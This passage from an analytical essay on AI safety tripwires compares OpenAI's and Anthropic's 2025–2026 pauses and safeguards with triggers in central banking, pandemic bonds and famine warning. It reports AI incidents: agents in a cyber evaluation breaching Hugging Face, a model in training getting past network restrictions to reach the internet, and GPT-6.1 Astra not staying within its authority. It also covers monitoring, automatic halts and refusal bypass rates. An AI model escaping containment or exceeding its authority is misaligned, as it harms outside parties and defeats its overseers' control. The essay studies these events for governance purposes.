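That second reason is sound, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse. It also makes public reporting least effective for this threshold. Readers can learn that a respected evaluator is worried but can't examine why, and the evaluator can't require anything. A regulator with legal access could see the same evidence without publishing it, and could act on it.

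### Tripwires in general, or only lone ones?

Some of these problems would affect any tripwire. A government that tried to define the automation of AI research would have had the same difficulties as Anthropic, and might have revised its definition more slowly. It would also have struggled in 2023 to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Anthropic decided to require a strong argument that the risk is contained, instead of a fixed list of controls. Regulators could do the same, but someone would have to judge each argument, and the company admits that people may disagree widely about what makes a good one.

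Any rule creates some pressure to find that no threshold has been crossed, because developers hold most of the evidence, but the pressure is much worse when the developer also decides whether one has been crossed.

The main reasons Anthropic dropped its pause commitment apply mostly to a company acting alone. A rule that applied to all developers would not give careless competitors the lead, although it might not cover foreign companies. Governments could provide some of the security help that Anthropic lacked, and no developer could cancel the rule by revising its own policy. The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on one company's promise of an open-ended pause, but much weaker evidence against fixed responses that an outside body enforces.

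Anthropic gave up its own commitment to stop, but it is asking for a system in which others could stop it and its competitors together. Under the approach that version 3.0 describes as the best way to apply the stricter list, third parties would oversee all relevant developers. They would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Amodei has since called for laws that would let regulators block the release, internal use or training of a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

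## What set off the safeguards and pauses of 2025 and 2026

Where no regulator can block a model, its developer decides whether to hold it back. OpenAI and Anthropic faced that decision repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and the table sorts the main cases by cause. Some precautions followed a capability threshold in a published policy, some followed an incident in which a model did something its developer had tried to prevent, and some followed a judgement that no stated rule clearly required.

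| Date | What the company did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Threshold, which it could not rule out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology | Threshold, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber capability | Threshold, as a precaution |
| July to August 2026 | OpenAI stopped some research use of its models and paused part of their training for two weeks | Mainly an incident, the Hugging Face breach |
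| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI paused work on its Astra model that did not meet new security controls | Threshold, which it could not rule out |
| Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of this kind | Incident and threshold together |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments | Probably incidents |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" and restricted its strongest cyber functions | Threshold |
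| Late September 2026 | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | Incident |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement, after alignment tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed training its next model | Judgement |

Thresholds mostly led the two companies to add safeguards or restrict access, while the broadest pauses followed incidents. Eleven cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially because the companies chose what to publish and several causes overlap.

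### Two models treated as High

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety policy, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

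OpenAI first used the High level in July 2025, when it applied it as a precaution to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It had no firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same precaution for cyber capability in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In both cases OpenAI, like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to do without the safeguards.

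OpenAI also gave some notice, announcing in June 2025 that its models were approaching the biology threshold. That December, it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High for cyber capability. Supporters of tripwires want this kind of early preparation, but it also makes the safeguards almost a standing requirement.

### What a Critical rating required

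OpenAI wrote its rule for Critical models long before it had such a model. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its risk categories a minimal set of "tripwires" and rated each model's risk both before and after safeguards. The 2025 version changed most parts of the rule.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | When a model reaches Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | When a model reaches Critical; a forecast calls for extra safeguards |
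| Further development | Only with safeguards that bring the risk down to High; safety work is exempt | OpenAI must halt it until the company has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
| Release | Only with safeguards that bring the risk down to Medium | Only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Critical cyber capability, first condition | Working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects", without human help | The same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
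| Critical cyber capability, second condition | New strategies for attacking hardened targets, carried out from start to finish | Unchanged |
| Final decision | OpenAI's leadership, which the board may overrule | OpenAI's leadership, under the oversight of a board committee |

OpenAI can end the halt required by the 2025 rule by specifying a standard, so the rule is less strict than the word "halt" makes it sound. The company must still have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for this. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new version's clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards gave no required level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

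The revision made the rule more demanding in one respect, because a model could reach the new cyber threshold sooner. Few models are ever likely to defeat "all software projects", as the old one required. But OpenAI also removed persuasion, one of Karnofsky's six candidates for a tripwire. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

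In 2023 OpenAI had also described a hypothetical case very similar to the one it later faced. In it, staff find a better way to prompt a model and forecast that the next model will reach Critical cyber capability within six months. The company stops training the next model until it has safeguards that would keep the risk at High or below, and an outside audit then confirms them before development takes the model across the threshold.

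### Astra reaches the threshold

In the real case, OpenAI had days of warning instead of six months. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, drew on evaluations from the previous few days. The night before publication, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra except where that work met stricter security controls, and extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

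*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the rating 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

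These results are strong, but the first condition for a Critical rating requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the detailed examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI reached its conclusion by weighing all the evidence together, as its framework allows. Critics of voluntary tripwires expect developers to settle such doubts in their own favour, which OpenAI did not do. But like Anthropic in May 2025, it declared that its model had crossed the threshold when it believed the necessary safeguards were ready. The rating delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it. Announcing the rating also advertised Astra's capabilities, so it may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems.

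The rule was hardest to apply to development. On a strict reading of the 2025 text, OpenAI should have halted all further development of a Critical model until it had specified Critical-level standards. It stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. On 28 August, four days before the rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

In its September post, OpenAI says it considers two kinds of safeguards necessary at this level, one against people who misuse the model and one against a model that takes harmful action on its own. The post does not state a level of performance that an outsider could use to check whether Astra met the standard. A defender of OpenAI could still argue that the new controls were the missing standard, and that OpenAI had therefore met the condition for ending a halt before the halt was formally due.

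OpenAI therefore seems to have reinterpreted its rule for halting the whole model as a rule for pausing each piece of work until that work was secure. This may well be the more sensible rule, because stopping work in a secure environment could cause delays and add little safety. But OpenAI chose the interpretation itself while the model was waiting, and did not discuss the halting clause in its main posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September.

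OpenAI also appears not to have updated its framework when it expected to. In the 2025 version, it said it expected to do so before any of its models reached Critical, but when it gave Astra that rating, it still linked to the 2025 version and used its definition.

In those posts, however, OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To use the clause, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, show that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Competition may still have influenced OpenAI's decisions.

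### What the safeguards did

OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Other users got a more restricted version.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past the model's refusals. OpenAI also used classifiers to detect misuse and monitored risky accounts more closely. Karnofsky's standard for weapons advice was that a determined red team should reliably fail. Refusals alone would not have met that standard here, and the September post gives no success rate for attacks on all these safeguards combined.

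The safeguards also affected ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned they might block legitimate activity as misuse, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI was willing to accept these false alarms at first and planned to reduce them later. A company can adjust a filter in this way much more easily than it can adjust a delayed launch.

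### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was the year's most consequential incident, and it did not involve Astra.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using for its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach, but they had not covered this research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its leading training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

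This is a weakness in how companies place tripwires. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to let it use its abilities, often with some safeguards removed. A policy that requires most protections at release may leave the test itself without enough protection. The 2025 framework did require protection against misaligned High models, but for "large-scale internal deployment".

After the breach, OpenAI immediately stopped using its leading models in research whenever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. Afterwards it monitored far more of its research, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used.

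OpenAI and the press weighed the causes differently. On 18 August the company said it was slowing down because of both the breach and Astra's possible Critical rating. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause to a model that had escaped its test environment. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed it to faster progress in capabilities and presented it as keeping a commitment to step in when capabilities outpaced safety work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new measures were more than a reaction to the breach.

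The breach is the better explanation for the two-week pause. In September OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen the systems it used for training. The threshold also had some clear effects. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it began to require more monitoring than it required for other models whenever anyone used Astra with tools. Both causes mattered, but a company has some reason to emphasise the threshold, because following a plan looks better than responding to an accident.

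Axios reports that after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its policy had contained no cyber threshold that spring, so the incidents are a much more likely cause of the pauses than a capability rating.

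### Pauses over what a model does

Thresholds in frontier safety frameworks mostly concern models' capabilities, but OpenAI stopped work twice in September because of its models' actions or tendencies.

On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This was among the broadest pauses of the period, but no capability threshold required it.

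OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority during internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company had held it back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

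The table lists this as a judgement, though on a strict reading it could be an application of the rule for Critical models. OpenAI requires protection against a Critical model that acts on its own, and evidence of alignment is one form of protection. A model that exceeds its authority might therefore fail the test for release. But the 2025 framework does not specify how often a model may do so, so someone had to decide that GPT-6.1 Astra did it too often. OpenAI did not hold back the whole generation. Its news page, *Safety*, lists a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

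Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has also adopted several fixed responses, some of which are closer to tripwires than anything in its framework. Under a procedure it described in August, staff in the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert if monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

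OpenAI now also trains its leading models without live internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also order research work to stop, and the model then stops producing output within 35 seconds.

Fixed responses are much easier to use in these cases than for a Critical rating. An internet connection is a definite event that software can detect at once, and OpenAI can restart a job after a false alarm. Establishing that Astra was Critical took weeks of tests and a good deal of judgement, and acting on that rating was far more disruptive.

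OpenAI has also moved towards permanent requirements, which apply whether or not a model crosses a capability threshold. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In November the company added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

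It isn't clear how these requirements will fit into the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, and at the end of September it was still working on a revision to codify the new practices. The safety posts on its news page from 7 October to 9 November include no revised version, so the 2025 rule for Critical models probably remained in force.

### What governments did

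Sarma and colleagues argued against tripwires partly on the grounds that no single AI milestone had changed policy dramatically. Governments did more in 2026, but their actions are hard to attribute to a milestone.

State laws came too early to be a response to Astra or the Hugging Face breach. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fitted legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after the summer's events, but the state had settled it by April, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

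After those events, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The US announced the agreement on 25 September, after a summit between the two presidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026) describes it as part of wider negotiations. The incident channel suggests that the negotiators had incidents in mind, but governments usually prepare summits long in advance, and the two countries had other reasons to talk.

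Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and its reported terms deal more with how companies supervise themselves than with what level of capability should lead to action.

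The accord came four weeks after OpenAI rated Astra Critical, but the rating alone evidently did not persuade Trump to act. In mid-September, Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) reported that he still rejected new guardrails. Between then and the signing, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Anthropic's chief executive had also publicly called for the industry to slow down. Any of these events, or negotiations that had begun earlier, could have influenced the White House.

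A capability finding, an incident and an appeal from industry had all happened within about ten weeks, so almost anything a government did that autumn would have followed all three. The order of events can rule out a cause, as it does for the New York law, but it can't establish one. Better evidence would be records of the negotiations, or a participant's account of what changed the president's mind.

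RAND's premise therefore needs only a modest revision. Governments did respond to AI in 2026, but the federal accord was not binding, and no single milestone clearly led to it. The premise fits the companies less well, since they had tied actions to thresholds in advance and carried out at least some of them. Outsiders can use OpenAI's written rule to question whether the company should have halted work on Astra, but they can't accuse the US government of breaking a commitment, because it had not promised any particular response to a Critical model.

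## Triggers in central banking, disaster finance and famine warning

AI companies have been applying capability thresholds for only a few years, and they control most of the evidence about how well the thresholds have worked. Central banks, disaster insurers and aid agencies have also tied decisions to published numbers, and the outcomes of several of these schemes are now known.

### The Federal Reserve's 6.5%

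After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero and had little room to cut further. It could still encourage spending by persuading people that rates would stay low. But a central bank that makes such a promise may prefer to raise rates once people have borrowed and spent, a problem known as time inconsistency.

In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) attached numbers to the promise. It expected to keep the rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as three conditions held: unemployment was above 6.5%, the Fed's inflation projection for one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5%, and long-term inflation expectations stayed stable. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013), Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, calls these numbers "thresholds, not triggers". When unemployment fell to 6.5%, the Fed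 would consider raising the rate but might decide against it.

The 6.5% threshold was therefore a reassessment trigger. Above it, the Fed had all but committed itself to inaction unless inflation became a problem. At 6.5%, that commitment ended and a review began.

By December 2013 unemployment was down to 7%, and the Fed added that it would probably hold the rate near zero "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%. A reporter asked why it didn't simply name a lower number. Bernanke replied that unemployment was probably the best single indicator, but that below 6.5% the Fed also wanted to look at hiring, resignations, vacancies, long-term unemployment and wages, which it couldn't reduce to another unemployment threshold.

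In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, the Fed abandoned its 6.5% unemployment threshold. Janet Yellen, Bernanke's successor, explains in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014) that jobs had recovered faster than the Fed expected and inflation had been lower. The threshold had been easy to choose because an economy with unemployment above 6.5% was plainly far from full employment, but one number was no longer enough as the economy neared that goal. Similarly, quick tests of dangerous AI capabilities are no longer enough once models pass them.

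The Fed said its intentions hadn't changed, but one member of its rate-setting committee, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the new wording. He believed it weakened the credibility of the Fed's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2% (Federal Reserve, 2014). The Fed didn't raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5% (PBS, *Watch live Fed Chair Janet Yellen news conference*).

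Over the same period the Fed ran another policy that had no numerical threshold. It was buying $85 billion of bonds a month and had promised to continue until the outlook for jobs improved "substantially". In December 2013 it decided there had been enough progress to cut purchases to $75 billion a month, with further small cuts if the data allowed. Because the criterion was vague, the Fed had to argue that 2.9 million new jobs and a fall of more than a percentage point in unemployment were enough. For the policy with a numerical threshold, it had to explain why reaching the threshold would change so little. Neither approach clearly served it better.

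### The Bank of England's 7%

The Bank of England adopted a similar threshold in August 2013, when its interest rate was 0.5% and unemployment was 7.8%. Its *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) states that the Bank intended not to raise the rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The Bank chose unemployment because the figure is widely understood, fairly stable, and rarely revised by much. In a letter to the finance minister, the Bank's governor, Mark Carney (2013), described 7% as a "way station" where the Bank would reassess the economy.

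The guidance had three escape clauses, which the Bank called knockouts. It would stop applying if the rate-setting committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months' time, if people's medium-term expectations of inflation no longer stayed close to the 2% target, or if low rates posed a threat to financial stability that regulators couldn't contain. A separate committee, not the rate-setters, judged whether the last clause applied. A knockout, like the threshold itself, would lead only to a review. These clauses were much more precise than the ones AI companies have written about their competitors.

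The Bank's forecast of when unemployment would reach 7% was badly wrong.

| Date of forecast | When unemployment would reach 7% |
|---|---|
| August 2013, Bank of England | As likely after the third quarter of 2016 as before |
| November 2013, Bank of England | A two in five chance in the fourth quarter of 2014 |
| January 2014, outside forecasters | February 2015 |
| February 2014, Bank of England | By spring 2014 |
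| **Outcome** | **6.9% in the three months to February 2014** |

The November figure comes from City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*, and the outside forecast comes from the Bank of England's *Minutes January 2014* (2014). An event that the Bank had thought might be more than three years away happened in about six months.

The measurement was sound. The Bank had expected companies to meet rising demand partly by getting more out of each worker, but productivity hardly improved and companies hired people instead. Almost half a million more people found work in the months after the announcement, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014).

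Carney had argued that the threshold would cope with such a surprise. If productivity recovered strongly, unemployment would fall slowly and rates would stay low for longer, and if productivity was weak, the reverse would happen. But when unemployment fell quickly, the Bank left rates alone. Inflation had come down to its 2% target, and staff had lowered their estimate of the unemployment rate that the economy could sustain to between 6% and 6.5%. The Bank published broader guidance in February 2014, before the data showed that unemployment had crossed the threshold. It now saw room for the economy to recover further before it first raised rates. After that, it expected to raise them only gradually, to use up the spare capacity within two to three years.

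If 7% had been a tripwire, the Bank would have raised rates that spring. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) puts inflation at 1.6% in March, already below target, and spare capacity at 1% to 1.5% of national output. A rise would probably have been a mistake by the Bank's own standards. The Bank of England (2017) did not raise the rate until November 2017, when it voted 7–2 to increase it to 0.5%. That only returned the rate to its 2014 level, because the Bank had cut it in the meantime.

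Of these cases, this one best supports Sarma and colleagues' argument that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. The Bank picked a good indicator and measured it well, but would still have done the wrong thing if it had fixed its response in advance. The case also suggests that a threshold can be useful without a fixed response. In January 2014 the outside forecasters brought forward the date they expected unemployment to reach 7%, but not the date they expected a rate rise. They had evidently understood that the Bank would not automatically raise rates at the threshold. Financial markets barely reacted when the new guidance replaced the old.

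Neither central bank had to keep a painful promise, though. In February 2014 the Bank of England put the chance of inflation reaching the knockout level at about one in three, well short of the required one in two, and American inflation was below target throughout. Both would probably have kept rates low anyway. So these cases are weak evidence about whether an institution will honour a threshold when it badly wants to do otherwise, which is the main worry about AI companies.

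### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility was much closer to a pure tripwire. The Bank launched it in 2016, after donors had been slow to raise money for the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa. Investors bought bonds that paid interest, but lost some or all of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met written criteria. Conventional insurance provided additional money. The Bank had no authority to release the investors' money for an outbreak that did not meet the criteria, however bad it was.

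The criteria varied by disease. For Ebola, the journalist Karin Strohecker reports that 250 deaths would release $45 million, with a further stage at 750 deaths. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports that payment also required at least 20 deaths in a second country within a set period, and that deaths had to be rising at a minimum rate.

The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 met the first condition. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* reported 2,169 deaths at one point in the epidemic, nearly nine times the 250 required. But at the time of MyJoyOnline's report, a neighbouring country had confirmed only three infections, all traced back to Congo. The outbreak ended in 2020 without any payment from the bonds or the insurance. Congo did receive $61.4 million from the facility's smaller, more flexible cash window, according to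 the World Bank (2020).

Michael Bennett, a World Bank official, told Strohecker that the bonds were meant to cover cross-border events. In that sense the trigger worked as designed. The Oxford economist Andrew Farlow objected to the design, arguing that anyone who wanted the money to arrive early, when it would do the most good, would have dropped the requirement for spread to other countries.

Requiring several conditions at once makes a trigger much less likely to go off. Let each cᵢ be 1 if an outbreak meets condition i and 0 if it does not. The bonds paid only if

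$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i = 1$$

so one unmet condition cancelled the rest. Suppose that a real emergency has a 90% chance of meeting each of five conditions, independently. It meets all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, and the scheme misses about two emergencies in five. *The Moral Check* had the opposite structure, in which a single breach was enough to block a model. If each of five tests has a 10% chance of a false alarm, that rule blocks 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of harmless models. The numbers are invented, but anyone who writes a compound threshold for AI has to choose between these errors, and the word "and" or "or" in the rule may matter more than the level of any single test.

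COVID-19 did meet the conditions. The Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021) lists them: more than 250 cases and at least 250 deaths in developing countries, more than 12 weeks since the outbreak began, at least 20% of cases confirmed by a laboratory, and spread to at least two countries with at least 20 deaths. The events that followed took months.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
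| 31 March | The pandemic meets the last of the conditions |
| 16 April | An independent calculation agent confirms it |
| 27 April | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| By 30 September | The countries have received all the money |

The first date comes from Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*, and the second and third come from the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* and *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020). The payment averaged about $3 million per country.

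Whether this was late depends on what the money was for. At the end of March, the world's poorest countries had together reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the global total, so most of them could still use the money to prepare (although some were probably missing many cases because they lacked tests). But the facility's stated purpose was to help stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics, which it could hardly do when its conditions required a 12-week wait and 250 deaths. After the trigger was met, deciding how to divide the money took almost four more weeks.

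The World Bank did not renew the insurance, and the facility closed in April 2021.

### Somalia's famine of 2011

In Somalia the monitoring was good, but nobody had promised to act at any particular reading. Two services, one run by the UN and the other funded by the United States, tracked rainfall, harvests, food prices and child malnutrition. Christopher Hillbruner and Grainne Moloney, who worked for the services, describe the crisis in *When early warning is not enough* (2012). The services began to warn of a crisis in the second half of 2010. By March 2011 they were warning that famine was possible if the spring rains failed as the autumn rains had. The spring rains failed, and donors greatly increased their aid only after the UN declared a famine in parts of southern Somalia on 20 July.

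Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, around half of them children under five.

The famine declaration ended up acting as a trigger, though no one had designed it as one, and it was badly suited to the job. The UN's standard for famine requires that at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, that more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and that at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. In an area of 500,000 people, that means 100 deaths a day before officials can declare a famine. If a donor waits for the declaration, help will come too late for many people. When officials have not agreed on an earlier threshold, they may well wait until they reach one they cannot ignore.

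A trigger that released money in January would have removed only some of the obstacles. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had banned many aid agencies, and other agencies feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism law if al-Shabaab obtained their supplies. Acting early also does not always require a trigger. When drought threatened another famine in Somalia in 2017, donors acted much sooner without any automatic rule, and the country avoided famine. But they were prompted by recent memories of 2011, and most dangers from AI have no comparable precedent to prompt action.

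### Paying before the flood

Aid agencies have since moved towards anticipatory action, in which a fund agrees beforehand to release money when a forecast reaches a set level. An early UN scheme covered floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. A forecast of severe flooding about ten days ahead would start preparations, and a second, about five days ahead, would release the money. In July 2020 both forecasts reached their set levels, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households before the flood peaked.

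In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Ashley Pople and colleagues compared households that had received the payments with similar households that had not. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were also eating better, had lost fewer assets, and had taken on less expensive debt.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The recipients weren't chosen at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. The main comparison is also between cash and no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying before the flood, which is the part that depends on the trigger.

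### What the successful triggers had in common

The cases differ in how well people could measure the indicator, how much harm a mistaken response would do, and whether the means to respond were ready.

| Scheme | Quality of the indicator | Cost of responding needlessly | Means ready beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed and Bank of England | Very good for unemployment, weaker for spare capacity | High, as an early rate rise could stall a recovery | Yes |
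| Pandemic bonds | Fair, but dependent on testing in poor countries | Moderate, and investors bore it | Yes |
| Somalia 2011 | Good | Moderate, since other emergencies needed the aid | No |
| Bangladesh 2020 | Good at a range of days | Low, since poor households would have kept about $53 | Yes |

Automatic release worked best in Bangladesh, the only case that combined a well-measured indicator, a response that would do little harm if mistaken, and money already set aside. In Somalia the money wasn't available. The central banks had the indicator and the money, but a mistaken rate rise would have done serious harm, so they were right to keep the decision for themselves.

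The pandemic bonds did not pay out in Congo, where thousands of people died, even though the money was ready and the counts were usable. The problem was the trigger level, which required deaths to accumulate in more than one country, whereas the Bangladeshi scheme acted on a forecast. Investors also had to accept the terms, and stricter payout conditions made the bonds safer to buy. GlobalCapital reports the criticism that the terms favoured bondholders over the people who needed the money. An AI company that writes its own thresholds has a similar interest in setting strict conditions for a costly pause.

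A few schemes can't establish a general law, but the pattern agrees with the worked example of rules and discretion, in which the case for a fixed response depended on the stakes and the quality of the test. Some AI responses already fit the Bangladeshi model, such as OpenAI's automatic halt to a training job when a model reaches the internet. Filters on biology questions come fairly close if the developer has built them in advance. A pause of many months is more like a rate rise, since a mistake would be expensive and decision-makers will want to consider everything they know before acting.

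### Where AI is different

Flood forecasters can use decades of river records to work out how often a proposed trigger would have gone off, and how often a flood would have followed, before anyone commits money to it. Nobody can do this for a virology test or a time horizon, because no model with a known score has yet caused a catastrophe, so the false-alarm rate of an AI tripwire is a guess. The designers of the pandemic bonds were slightly better placed, since they could study earlier epidemics, but COVID-19 was still the first pandemic caused by a coronavirus.

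AI tests also become outdated. The Bank of England's forecast was useless within months, but its measure of unemployment was as good in 2014 as in 2013. With an AI threshold, both the forecast and the measure can fail, because models may master the test, as with FrontierMath's hardest problems, or testers may have to correct their method, as METR did. A rule that names a particular test may be out of date before any model reaches the stated level, so someone needs the authority to replace the test without loosening the rule.

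The most serious difference is that AI developers can influence the measurements that would set off a trigger. No employer can move national unemployment to avoid a rate rise, and a river does not respond to a forecast. Investors in the pandemic bonds stood to lose heavily from a payout, but they did not count the deaths, and an independent agent decided whether the outbreak had met the conditions. An AI developer often measures its own systems and stands to lose from a positive result. Missing data can also disable a trigger when everyone is honest, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found when they tested rules for reporting AI incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

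AI companies have an easier task than the aid agencies did in one respect, because a developer can hold back a model the same day, without raising money from donors or negotiating with an armed group.

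## Designs between an automatic trigger and mere monitoring

Governments and companies can set part of a response in advance and leave the rest open. They can specify when someone must make a decision, what happens if no one does, or how the response should grow as evidence accumulates.

### Review by a deadline

Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessment triggers but name no reviewer or date. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for developers to adapt, supplies both. The developer runs a full evaluation whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated, and every six months to catch improvements made after training. A named person is responsible for the evaluations, and a committee and an outside organisation decide which dangerous capabilities can be ruled out.

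A deadline addresses the complaint that tracking doesn't lead to decisions, but reviewers can still meet on time and postpone the decision. Under the sample policy, a developer that can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities must halt frontier development until it can. This gives a developer that wants to continue a reason to finish the review. Four weeks is probably enough to check security but far too short for a laboratory trial with novices, so reviewers of a biological threshold would have to rely on weaker evidence.

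### A default that an official can override

Under a default with override, the response takes effect when an indicator crosses the threshold, unless a named official publishes reasons for an exception. This design answers the objection that nobody can foresee the circumstances of a crossing, since the official can take them into account. If the official does nothing, the response still takes effect.

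The invented numbers from the earlier comparison of rules and discretion show when this helps. There, responding to every alarm cost 0.50. If people dismiss a share f of false alarms and a share b of true ones, the expected cost is

$$0.50 - 0.12f + 1.62b$$

If ordinary reviewers dismiss two thirds of false alarms and one in ten true alarms, the loss is 0.58, which is worse than under the rule. Suppose an official who must sign and publish the reasons is more cautious, and dismisses one third of false alarms and one in fifty true alarms. The loss is then 0.49, slightly better than under the rule. Publication helps only if it discourages wrong dismissals much more than correct ones.

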